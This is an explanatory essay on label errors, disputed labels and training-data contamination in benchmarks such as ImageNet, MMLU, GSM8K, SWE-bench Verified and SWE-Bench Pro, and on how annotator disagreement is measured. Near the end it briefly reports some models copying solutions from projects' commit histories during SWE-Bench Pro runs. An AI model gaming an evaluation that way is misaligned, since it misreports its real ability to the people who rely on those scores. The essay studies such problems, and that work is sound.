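Beyer and colleagues wanted annotators to compare labels instead of confirming a single one. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team used models to shortlist labels for each picture. They tested 19 models on 256 pictures labeled by five computer vision experts and kept six whose suggestions covered 97.1% of the experts' labels. Where all the models' predictions matched the original label, the team kept it without asking annotators. Five crowd workers judged each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, seeing up to eight candidate labels at a time. The team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method, counting the original label as a sixth rating for animals. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no labels left.

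Under the new scoring, an answer is right if it matches any of a picture's labels. The original labels scored 90.02%, and the two best single models scored 90.55% and 90.54%, each a lead of about 250 pictures. So on pictures where either the model or the original label was right, but not both, each model was right slightly more often than the label.

The models' scores on the original labels were higher than they should have been, though. Most pictures in the "desktop computer" class also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time, apparently because they had learned which object the image search had been for.

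The weak point in this design is the shortcut for pictures on which every model agreed with the original label. It left about half the validation set unexamined, and any false label that every model repeated stayed in place. Many of the models had learned from training labels produced by the same search process, so some probably repeated its mistakes.

A year later, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm called confident learning to search ten test sets of images, text and audio for label errors. The algorithm uses the probabilities that a model gives each class for an item whose label it wasn't trained on. From these it estimates how often items that belong to one class are labeled as another. These rates differ between pairs of classes; for example, a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah"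 than "CD player". The algorithm then flags as many items as it estimates are mislabeled, starting with those where another class's probability most exceeds that of the recorded class. For each flagged item the team checked, five crowd workers reported whether they saw the recorded label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The team counted an error if fewer than three workers supported the recorded label.

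On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the team estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. In ImageNet, the algorithm flagged 5,440 pictures, and the workers found label errors in 2,916 of them, or 5.83% of the validation set. But a majority chose the model's answer in only 1,428 cases. Accepting the model's answer for every flagged picture would have clearly corrected the label in about a quarter of cases and discarded 2,524 labels that the workers supported.

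Experts then examined a sample that included pictures the algorithm had not flagged, and found errors in 16% of the unflagged ones. This raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet to about 20%. That figure includes some valid labels, because in more than half of the faulty unflagged pictures the original label was valid and another was valid too.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether correcting the labels changes which model ranks best. The ranking of 34 models stayed largely the same across the whole validation set, but it reversed on the pictures with a clear correction. There, the large model NASNet ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The team calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such pictures made up about 9% of the test instead of 2.9%. They suspect that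 larger models are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels.

The way they selected the pictures probably exaggerates the reversal. ResNet-50 supplied the corrected label for every one of them, so models that resemble ResNet-50 have an advantage. A model that gave the original label for any of these pictures is automatically marked wrong on it.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake a top model made on 20,000 validation pictures, for which an earlier team had recorded several valid labels where needed. The model scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of these, it gave an answer that nobody had reviewed before. Five panelists voted on each, and when they were split, those in the minority argued their case. In 140 of the 221 cases, the panel either accepted the new answer or found the existing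 label wrong.

The panel reviewed all 676 answers and decided that 298, or 44%, were not clear mistakes. In one case, the model answered "fly" and the label was "bee", but the insect was a bee-fly, which is a fly. In another, the model called a yellow car a taxi, although the car had no taxi sign. As with the snake, the panel's decision depended on information from outside the picture. The panel recognized a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found the same car model and license plate design. About 41% of the 378 remaining mistakes would be obvious to most people, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough.

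The review raised the model's score to 97.9%. Reviewing only a model's mistakes can hardly lower its score.

The corrections also conflict with one another. Kisel and colleagues found that more than one team had reviewed 57.2% of the validation pictures, but all the teams involved had given identical labels for only 33% of the set. Where the teams agreed, the original label was right nearly 94% of the time. Much of the conflict arose because the teams interpreted the classes differently.

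### The 2026 relabeling

In 2026, Volkov and colleagues published new labels for all 50,000 validation pictures. They trained seven annotators and grouped related classes so that easily confused ones came up together. The annotators saw suggestions from two models beside each picture but could ignore them. They could also consult outside sources such as iNaturalist, which has expert-verified photographs of wildlife.

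The team had expected to write reliable instructions in advance but discovered many problems only during the labeling. Some class names did not fit their pictures. WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum" should cover ears of grain in general, but nearly all the pictures show corn. Every validation picture in the "canoe" class shows a kayak. An annotator who followed the dictionary would have to reject almost all the pictures in such classes, and the team preferred renaming a class to losing its pictures.

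Other problems came from single pictures, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether an object's reflection counts as the object. The team also asked annotators at first to label every visible object, but they found objects a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The team then revised the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first viewing. Like Chisholm, the annotators let particular cases correct the general rule. But a bad definition affects every picture in its class, and definitions fitted to the validation pictures may not suit the training set, where pictures labeled "canoe" mostly do show canoes.

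Their counts break down as follows.

| What the new labels imply about the original one | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and the only valid label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Valid, but incomplete | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Wrong, with one valid label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Wrong, with several valid labels | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Wrong, because no listed class appears | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows make up the 12% of original labels that Volkov and colleagues call incorrect. They also find that 33.3% of all pictures have several valid labels, compared with 14.9% in the relabeling by Beyer and colleagues, and attribute their higher figure to labeling exhaustively from the start. The number of incomplete labels therefore depends partly on the instructions. The number of false labels depends less on how thoroughly people look, but it still depends on the definitions, as the ferrets show.

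The new labels helped some models much more than others. The scores below leave out pictures that show no listed class.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Pictures with one valid label, where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP2-g, trained on images and text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a general language model that accepts images | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

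Of the ten models tested, those trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2 points, while general language models gained 5 to 6. Some of the gain comes from easier scoring, since any valid label now counts. But EVA-02, which has the highest overall score, does worst of the three where the original label was wrong. The published counts imply that it repeated the rejected label on at least a third of the pictures that had a wrong original label and a valid replacement, so its lead on the old benchmark came partly from matching wrong labels.

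To remove the effect of easier scoring, Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 sections of pictures, each with exactly one labeled object. On these, SigLIP2-g scored 78.9% and EVA-02 scored 77.8%, reversing their order.

### When GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators

Volkov and colleagues also discuss hard pictures where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with their trained annotators. They report that the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half of these cases, and in the other half "disagreed with the model and were right". They took this result from the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, but the figures in that study are less favorable to the annotators.

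That study began with new labels for 31,250 pictures in 625 classes, which left out most wildlife. The annotators had rejected the original label on 2,972 pictures that had valid new labels, and the team had annotators judge these pictures again. Each picture came with four answers in random order: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, the original label and the annotators' own first correction. The answers' sources were hidden, so the annotators could not defer to the model or defend their earlier work.

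On about half of these pictures, GPT-4o had given a usable answer that conflicted with the first correction. The second round of judgments on them had these results.

| Second judgment | Pictures with one label in the first correction | Pictures with several |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with the earlier label | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Kept at least part of the first correction, without GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
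| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

For pictures with one label, the annotators' earlier answer was upheld over GPT-4o's in less than a third of the disputes, and both were wrong in about a sixth. The first correction was completely wrong in 50.6% of these disputes, even though trained people had made it carefully.

The team had selected pictures on which the original label had already failed, and the annotators who judged the disputes were not specialists. "Accepted" also includes cases in which they added GPT-4o's answer to a label that was already right. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-4o should win half of its disagreements in general, but the study gives good support to looking at a picture again when a capable model disagrees with its label.

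### Labels that models helped to make

Volkov and colleagues have since begun a second check of their labels in which annotators see suggestions from large language models. They acknowledge that these suggestions may influence annotators even when the models aren't named. They also warn that using agreement among models to define label quality "risks entrenching current architectures' inductive biases", meaning the tendencies today's models share because of how they are built. For example, if an annotator can't tell two kinds of snake apart and accepts the wrong one because several models suggest it, those models' answers are marked correct, and a later model that identifies the snake correctly is marked wrong.

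The team takes a similar risk when it estimates errors in ImageNetV2, the evaluation set that Recht and colleagues built to imitate the original. The team looked only at pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. That shared answer conflicted with the new labels 4.74% of the time on ImageNet, and with the existing labels 11.15% of the time on ImageNetV2. The team treats the difference, 436 pictures, as a minimum number of false labels. This assumes that the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets. If the ImageNetV2 pictures are harder, some of the 436 are mistakes by the models.

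The suggestions shown to annotators probably don't explain why language models gained so much from the new labels. In the main round, the suggestions for whole pictures came from OpenCLIP, which is closer in design to SigLIP than to GPT-5.4, yet the SigLIP models gained only 2 to 3 points. The results for the weasel family also support this. On 159 of those pictures, scored against the expert's labels, GPT-4o rose from 64% to 84% and EVA-02 from 74% to 81%. A more direct test would be to have annotators label a random sample of pictures without suggestions and compare the results.

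## Widely used question sets: wrong answers and memorized answers

Anyone can look at an ImageNet picture and form an opinion about its label, but many language model benchmarks cover subjects like virology, law or the internals of a software library, where most people who see the score couldn't check the answers. False labels in these benchmarks can hide a model's real failures. A model can also match true labels because it saw the answers in training, even if it couldn't work them out.

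### Experts recheck MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students helped collect the questions from free online sources, and developers of language models have widely reported their models' scores on the set. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 random questions from each subject. They decided in turn whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the label matched it. They looked for each question's original source, but used their own judgment about whether to accept its answer.

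They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error.

| Error | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| The question is unclear or lacks information | 2.47% |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54% |
| The label is wrong and another option is correct | 1.42% |
| No option is correct | 0.62% |
| The options are unclear | 0.44% |

A model's choice could simply replace the label only in the third row's cases, which are less than a quarter of the total. In the other cases, someone has to rewrite the question, accept a second answer or drop the item. One econometrics question, for instance, refers to "equation 16", which it doesn't include. In some chemistry questions, software split the original text in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.

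The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had a wrong label. Logical Fallacies had 26 faulty questions and College Chemistry had 25, while nine subjects had none. Many of the wrong Virology labels belong to easy questions, such as one about what a pandemic is. Gema and colleagues suspect that someone introduced these mistakes while extracting the questions from their source, usually a virology textbook. If so, the textbook has the right answers and can be used to correct the labels.

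Checking a source doesn't always settle whether a label is correct. One question is about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013. The website Our World in Data seems to support the label, but a Transparency International survey conflicts with it.

The experts agreed more in some subjects than in others. Three of them judged the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question had an error, kappa was 1.0 for Formal Logic and 0.67 for Virology, so the count of 57 faulty Virology questions is less certain than the count of 13 in Formal Logic.

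When Gema and colleagues rescored ten leading models of the time on only the sound questions, some rankings changed. In Virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. But only 43 sound questions were left in that subject. Llama answered 40 of them correctly (93%) and the three models tied for fifth answered 39, so the change in rank mostly reflects how close the models' scores were.

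### Failures hidden among the bad labels

People tend to stop using a benchmark before any model masters it. Models typically score below 50% at first, then improve until their scores level off between 90% and 95%. People then attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move to a harder benchmark, as happened with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. This leaves developers little reason to fix a model's last few failures, or even to check whether they are real.

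Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen such benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one where at least one model's answer differed from the label. For a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, they relabeled everything. They corrected false labels and removed questions that contradicted themselves, allowed several answers or lacked something essential. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a reliable model should be able to score 100%.

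Reviewers removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K problems in a sample and corrected one label. The average model had missed about 10 of the original 300, and it still missed about five of the remaining 274. So some of its misses were real mistakes, even though the sample had more faulty problems than the model had misses.

These figures imply that the models gave the recorded answer to most of the faulty problems. In one of them, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The task is to find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. If "ten" is a slip for "twenty", the answer is 176. A model can match the label on such a problem by inferring the intended wording, even though the problem has no correct answer as stated.

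The real failures were on simple questions. In one, the models had to say what "it" refers to when a person without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of them chose the pen instead of the coffee. Three models tended to name the first event when asked which of two happened second. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and each of the three got over 85% of them wrong.

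In another question, 67 classrooms of 66 students fill exactly 737 six-seat buses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the division correctly, but then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded 737 up to 738. It made this mistake more often when the correct answer was prime or had few divisors. On similar problems with prime answers, it made the mistake 20% of the time.

The best model overall, OpenAI's o1, made no mistakes on ten of the fifteen sets but missed two of the 274 GSM8K problems. All these models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, and their companies have since replaced them.

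The team acknowledges that its cleaning can miss a faulty item if every model gives the recorded answer, as happened with the pictures that Beyer and colleagues kept without review. Experts also make mistakes. The platinum set and the recheck by Gema and colleagues share 100 high-school math questions, and the two teams agreed on 99. On the remaining question, Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert had marked a correct label as wrong.

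### Why reliability needs cleaner labels than a ranking

Suppose a company needs a model that fails on at most 2 questions in 1,000. Model A's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and model B's is 10 in 1,000. The company tests both on 1,000 questions, 20 of which have faulty labels that neither model matches. A is marked wrong on about 21 questions and B on about 30, so they score 97.9% and 97.0%.

The ranking is right, but the company has to subtract the misses caused by faulty labels to find out how often each model really fails, and it knows only roughly how many of those misses there are.

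| Faulty labels the company assumes | Real failures of A | Real failures of B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 |

The company would reject A in the first row but conclude that A is perfect in the last, where A's 21 misses are fewer than the 25 labels. A comes out ahead in every row because the faulty labels lower both models' scores by the same 20 points. The comparison becomes unreliable if one model repeats more of the false labels than the other, as some of the ImageNet models did.

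A benchmark with 2% faulty labels can often show which of two models is better, but it can't show that either fails only once in 1,000 questions. For that, the company needs to know almost exactly which labels are faulty. It also needs many more questions, because even with perfect labels, a model that fails on 1% of questions has a 37% chance of answering 100 of them without a mistake.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined coding benchmarks for tests that a program can pass only by using a name or file path that the task description never gives. In one benchmark, SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 tasks had such a test. Here too, removing the affected tests changed the scores but not the ranking.

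### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination occurs when benchmark items or their answers get into a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally because developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web.

Contamination can inflate a model's score even when every label is correct. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the questions in a benchmark and has memorized the answers to 30% of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It gets the memorized 30% right, plus 60% of the other 70%, and scores 72%. On new questions of the same kind, it will score 60%. Premises 1 and 2 of the benchmark inference hold, since the labels are correct and the model agrees with most of them, but premise 3 fails because the items no longer represent questions the model hasn't seen.

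A model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it, but questions with wrong labels can help show which. Suppose a copying error changed the label on a four-option question from B, the correct answer, to C. A model that knows the subject will choose B, and one that guesses will choose C about a quarter of the time. If a model keeps choosing the recorded option on such questions, it has probably seen the answer key. The evidence is weaker when the wrong label matches a common misconception, since the model could have learned it elsewhere.

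Gema and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in MMLU by comparing models' scores on faulty and sound questions. Models generally did worse on the faulty ones, as expected. But in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some did about as well or better on the faulty ones, and the team suggests that they may have memorized the answers.

This is weak evidence, judging by the team's own counts. Of the 18 faulty law questions, 11 have more than one correct option and only two have a wrong label. Of the 13 faulty Formal Logic questions, nine have more than one correct option and one has a wrong label. When two options are correct, a model can match the label by answering correctly. A better test would use the 33 wrong labels in Virology, particularly if most of them are copying errors.

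### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is based on a bug report or feature request that the developers have since dealt with. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the developers' fix, and has to write its own change. Hidden tests then check that the change does what the developers' fix did and that everything else still works. These tests serve as the label, so a change that passes them counts as correct.

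Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three engineers judged each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

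- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention. One task asks for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution fails if its function has any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. The developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
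- The other 5.1% have assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. An engineer who did everything the descriptions asked, but failed all 82, would score about 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, which is close to that figure.

OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task involves Django, a toolkit for building websites, and has tests that require a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. Passing such a test suggests memorization, as matching the wrong label on an exam question does,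 because a model can hardly work out an arbitrary name from the description.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the task, the developers' fix and the tests in front of it, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. In the strongest cases, these models recalled the following:

| Model | What it was given | What it recalled |
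|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | The task's ID and part of a sentence from its description | The developers' exact fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | The task's ID and topic | The file, the changed lines and a programmer's comment, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | The task's ID and a request for the text and fix | Details of the description and the fix, down to line numbers |

GPT-5 might have revealed the answers in its questions, so another model checked for that in each strong case, and people reviewed the published examples. These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the tasks or fixes in training. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so nobody can calculate from these findings how much of the 80.9% came from memory.

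Knowledge of a project's history can also be useful in real work. A programmer who remembered Django's release notes would have a fair advantage on the `edit_only` task too. But a company that wants a model to repair its private code can't count on this advantage, because the model wasn't trained on later versions of that code.

### The replacement, and where scores stand now

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The company's probes had found less memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

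In the audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own judgment before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks.

OpenAI's filter did far better than the models that Gema and colleagues tested as error detectors in 2024. The best of those models, which could consult Wikipedia passages, caught about 83% of MMLU's faulty questions, but most of the questions it flagged were fine. The engineers confirmed 87% of the tasks that OpenAI's filter flagged. The comparison is loose, because an agent gets much more evidence from code it can run than from an exam question.

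By the time of the audit, the best model was passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because for about 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little and let incomplete work through. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault, such as a test that requires a name the task never states. The same calculation from the agents' review leaves 26. The model may have remembered these fixes or inferred the missing names from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

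A model may also have looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. The firm had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

Model scores on MMLU rose from below 50% when the benchmark appeared in 2020 to 92.3% by late 2024. Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions and found 94.1% of them sound. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that tracks scores, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 94.9% on those 5,700 questions. At this level, a score depends heavily on whether the scorer drops the faulty questions, uses the corrected labels or keeps the old ones. If the scorer keeps the old labels, a model has to match some faulty ones to reach 94.9%.

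In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that anyone publishing a ranking also report the results of an audit, any unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. With both scores, a reader could see how much of a model's result depends on the doubtful items.

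## Language judgments on which people disagree

Many questions about language have no outside source that can settle them the way a textbook can settle a virology question or pedigree papers can settle a dog's breed. The evidence for an answer is how people understand the words, and careful readers sometimes understand them differently.

Natural language inference is a standard task of this kind. Each item has two sentences, and annotators decide whether the second follows from the first. The usual labels are entailment (the second sentence follows), contradiction (it can't be true if the first is) and neutral (it may or may not be true). In one item from SNLI, a benchmark based on photo captions, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with "a huge parachute attached to them", and the second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute."

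Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the recorded label is entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave the same item to 100 other people, and 50 chose each answer. Readers might choose entailment if they picture a skydiver coming down, or neutral if they picture a paraglider out for pleasure. If people are evenly divided, a random panel of five is equally likely to produce either label, so whether a model's answer is marked correct depends on luck.

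### Correcting agreement for chance

Annotators can agree often just because one answer is common. Suppose two annotators each say "follows" for 80 of 100 pairs. They both say it for 70 pairs and both say "doesn't follow" for 10, so they agree on 80%. But two people who said "follows" at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Gema and colleagues used for their MMLU experts, is the share of the remaining 32 points that the annotators achieved:

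κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each annotator had said "follows" for half the pairs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators.

Kappa doesn't measure why people disagree. Agreement of 80% could come from annotators who each make random mistakes on about 11% of yes-or-no items, or from annotators who make no mistakes but are evenly divided on 40% of the items. With 100 annotators per item, a majority vote would settle practically every item in the first case, but the 40% would stay divided in the second. Researchers need many labels for the same item to tell these cases apart.

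### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 online workers rate every pair. The workers moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

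The researchers reasoned that if disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single cluster around the true value, even if the cluster is wide. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten. For most pairs, one curve was enough. But 20% of the pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the one with extra clusters usually predicted the unseen ratings better. In one such pair, the raters were divided over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

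Nie and colleagues collected far more labels, 100 for each of 4,645 items. About a third of the items came from a related task, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations. The rest were items from SNLI and a similar benchmark, MNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had supported the label. Such items make up roughly 15% of each benchmark's development set, the part researchers use to check models while building them.

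Nie and colleagues screened workers for carelessness. Applicants first had to label five easy items correctly, and about 40% of those applying for the SNLI and MNLI items failed. Those who passed did 10 to 12 practice items. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check on which over 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these checks or missed four in a row. The remaining workers got about 92% of them right. Mistakes at that rate could produce a 93–7 split on an item with a clear answer, but not a 50–50 split.

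The new majority differed from the recorded label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one such item, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." The original vote was 3–2 for entailment, but the larger sample resolved the disagreement, with 93 of the 100 new workers choosing neutral.

For the parachute item, it didn't. To see whether such splits would recur, the team had a second group of 100 people label 200 items each from SNLI and MNLI. The two groups' answers were spread in nearly the same way, and their majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The second group's majority matched the original label on only 66% of the MNLI items.

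These results rule out random slips as the main explanation, but people can also share a mistake. If nonexperts had to name the snake in the ImageNet photograph that could be identified only from its origin, they might split evenly however many took part, even though one answer would be right.

Disagreement can also depend on who the annotators are. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) notes that annotators' backgrounds influence their labels and cites work on demographic and cultural differences. This matters especially for offensive language. The D3code dataset, which can be used to study it, has labels from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Suppose 70% of people in one country find a comment offensive, and 30% in another. A large panel from the first country will label it offensive, a large panel from the second will label it inoffensive, and a panel drawn equally from both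 will be divided. Adding more people from the same countries will make each panel's result more certain but won't bring the results closer together.

### Noise, an unclear question, or the answer itself

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten types under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behavior. Some researchers treat this disagreement as noise around one true answer, some as a sign that the question needs rewriting, and some as what a model should predict.

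Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method both assume that each item has one true answer. The best argument for this assumption is that a strict enough definition often supplies one. In formal logic, one sentence follows from another only if it is true in every possible situation where the other is true. Someone can glide for pleasure, so by that definition the parachute item is neutral and half of the 100 workers were wrong. The judgments on most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs also formed a single cluster, so the assumption often fits even without a strict definition.

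The workers weren't using the logician's definition of entailment. Under an influential definition from 2006, one sentence entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The label therefore describes how readers respond, and if half of them draw the inference and half don't, there is no typical response to record.

In 2005, the linguist Annie Zaenen and colleagues argued for a more precise definition of the task that would limit how much outside knowledge annotators may use and separate what a sentence strictly implies from what a speaker suggests by it. Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher, replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people and that systems should model the inferences people actually make. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that the field has mostly followed Manning. His approach is easier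 to run but leaves annotators to decide for themselves what it means for one sentence to follow from another.

If the question is unclear, its writers can write better instructions or let annotators discuss it. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) suggests that discussion would let annotators share the situations they each imagined and so agree on a label.

Giving people more context may not help. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed some raters a pair of words, others a pair of sentences, and others a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating neither implies nor rules out picnicking, but those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal were divided. The researchers call this result exploratory, since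 longer texts are also more tiring to judge. It is also weak evidence that clearer instructions wouldn't help, because the extra text didn't include guidance on which kinds of inference should count.

The case for keeping all the annotators' answers owes much to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued in 2015 that those answers can show a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank calls this "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the different views can't all be valid. She accepts a single label for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Taking a majority vote discards information about which items divided people, while dropping those items wastes data and can make models trained on the rest worse. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski add that applications should receive the uncertainty so that each can handle disputed inferences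 in its own way.

Benchmarks shouldn't always test whether a model can predict the spread of human answers. Many people would name the wrong city as Australia's capital, and a model that predicts how many has learned about people rather than about Australia. Plank also accepts that some labels are errors, and says that telling these apart from real variation is still an important challenge.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers and lists two kinds of response to disputed labels. Some researchers check labels and filter out weak annotators, while others build the disagreement into how they train and score models.

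### What an override would mean

If a question has one true answer, the earlier arithmetic applies, and the margin of the vote matters. Suppose each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. A 3–2 vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because two votes on each side cancel out. A 5–0 vote is right 99.9% of the time. If a model is right 90% of the time and errs independently, it has a 69% chance of being right when it disagrees with a 3–2 vote, but less than a 1% chance when it disagrees with a 5–0 vote. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a benchmark publishes only the winning label.

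If the question is unclear, replacing "entailment" with "neutral" settles nothing until someone decides what the question means, as with ImageNet's "sunglass" class.

If the spread of human answers is the correct answer, the label is a distribution, such as 50% entailment and 50% neutral. One way to score a model's predicted distribution is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each label and halves the sum. On the parachute item, a model that is certain of entailment and one that is certain of neutral are both 0.5 away from the human answers, while a model that predicts an even split is 0 away. Ordinary scoring against the recorded label would mark one of the two certain models right and the other wrong.

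A model can still correct a distribution that comes from too few people. In the original vote on the headphones item, 60% chose entailment. A model that predicted 10% would have been far from that figure but close to the 7% that Nie and colleagues later found among 100 people. Asking more people from the group whose judgments the benchmark is supposed to represent can settle such a conflict. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a related method that scores a model against one rater at a time and compares its score with those of panels of raters.

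Even a perfect prediction of how people's judgments will split leaves some decisions open. If 60% of users find a comment offensive, a website still has to decide whether to keep it or remove it.

### Three lexicographers and one label

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues corrected a benchmark of 4,917 such items, labeled with WordNet senses, in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026). They flagged 363 items on which at least six of eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then judged each flagged item independently. The screen highlighted senses that earlier annotation or the models had favored, but the lexicographers didn't know which sense was the old label or a model's choice. A sense needed two of the three votes to become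 the label.

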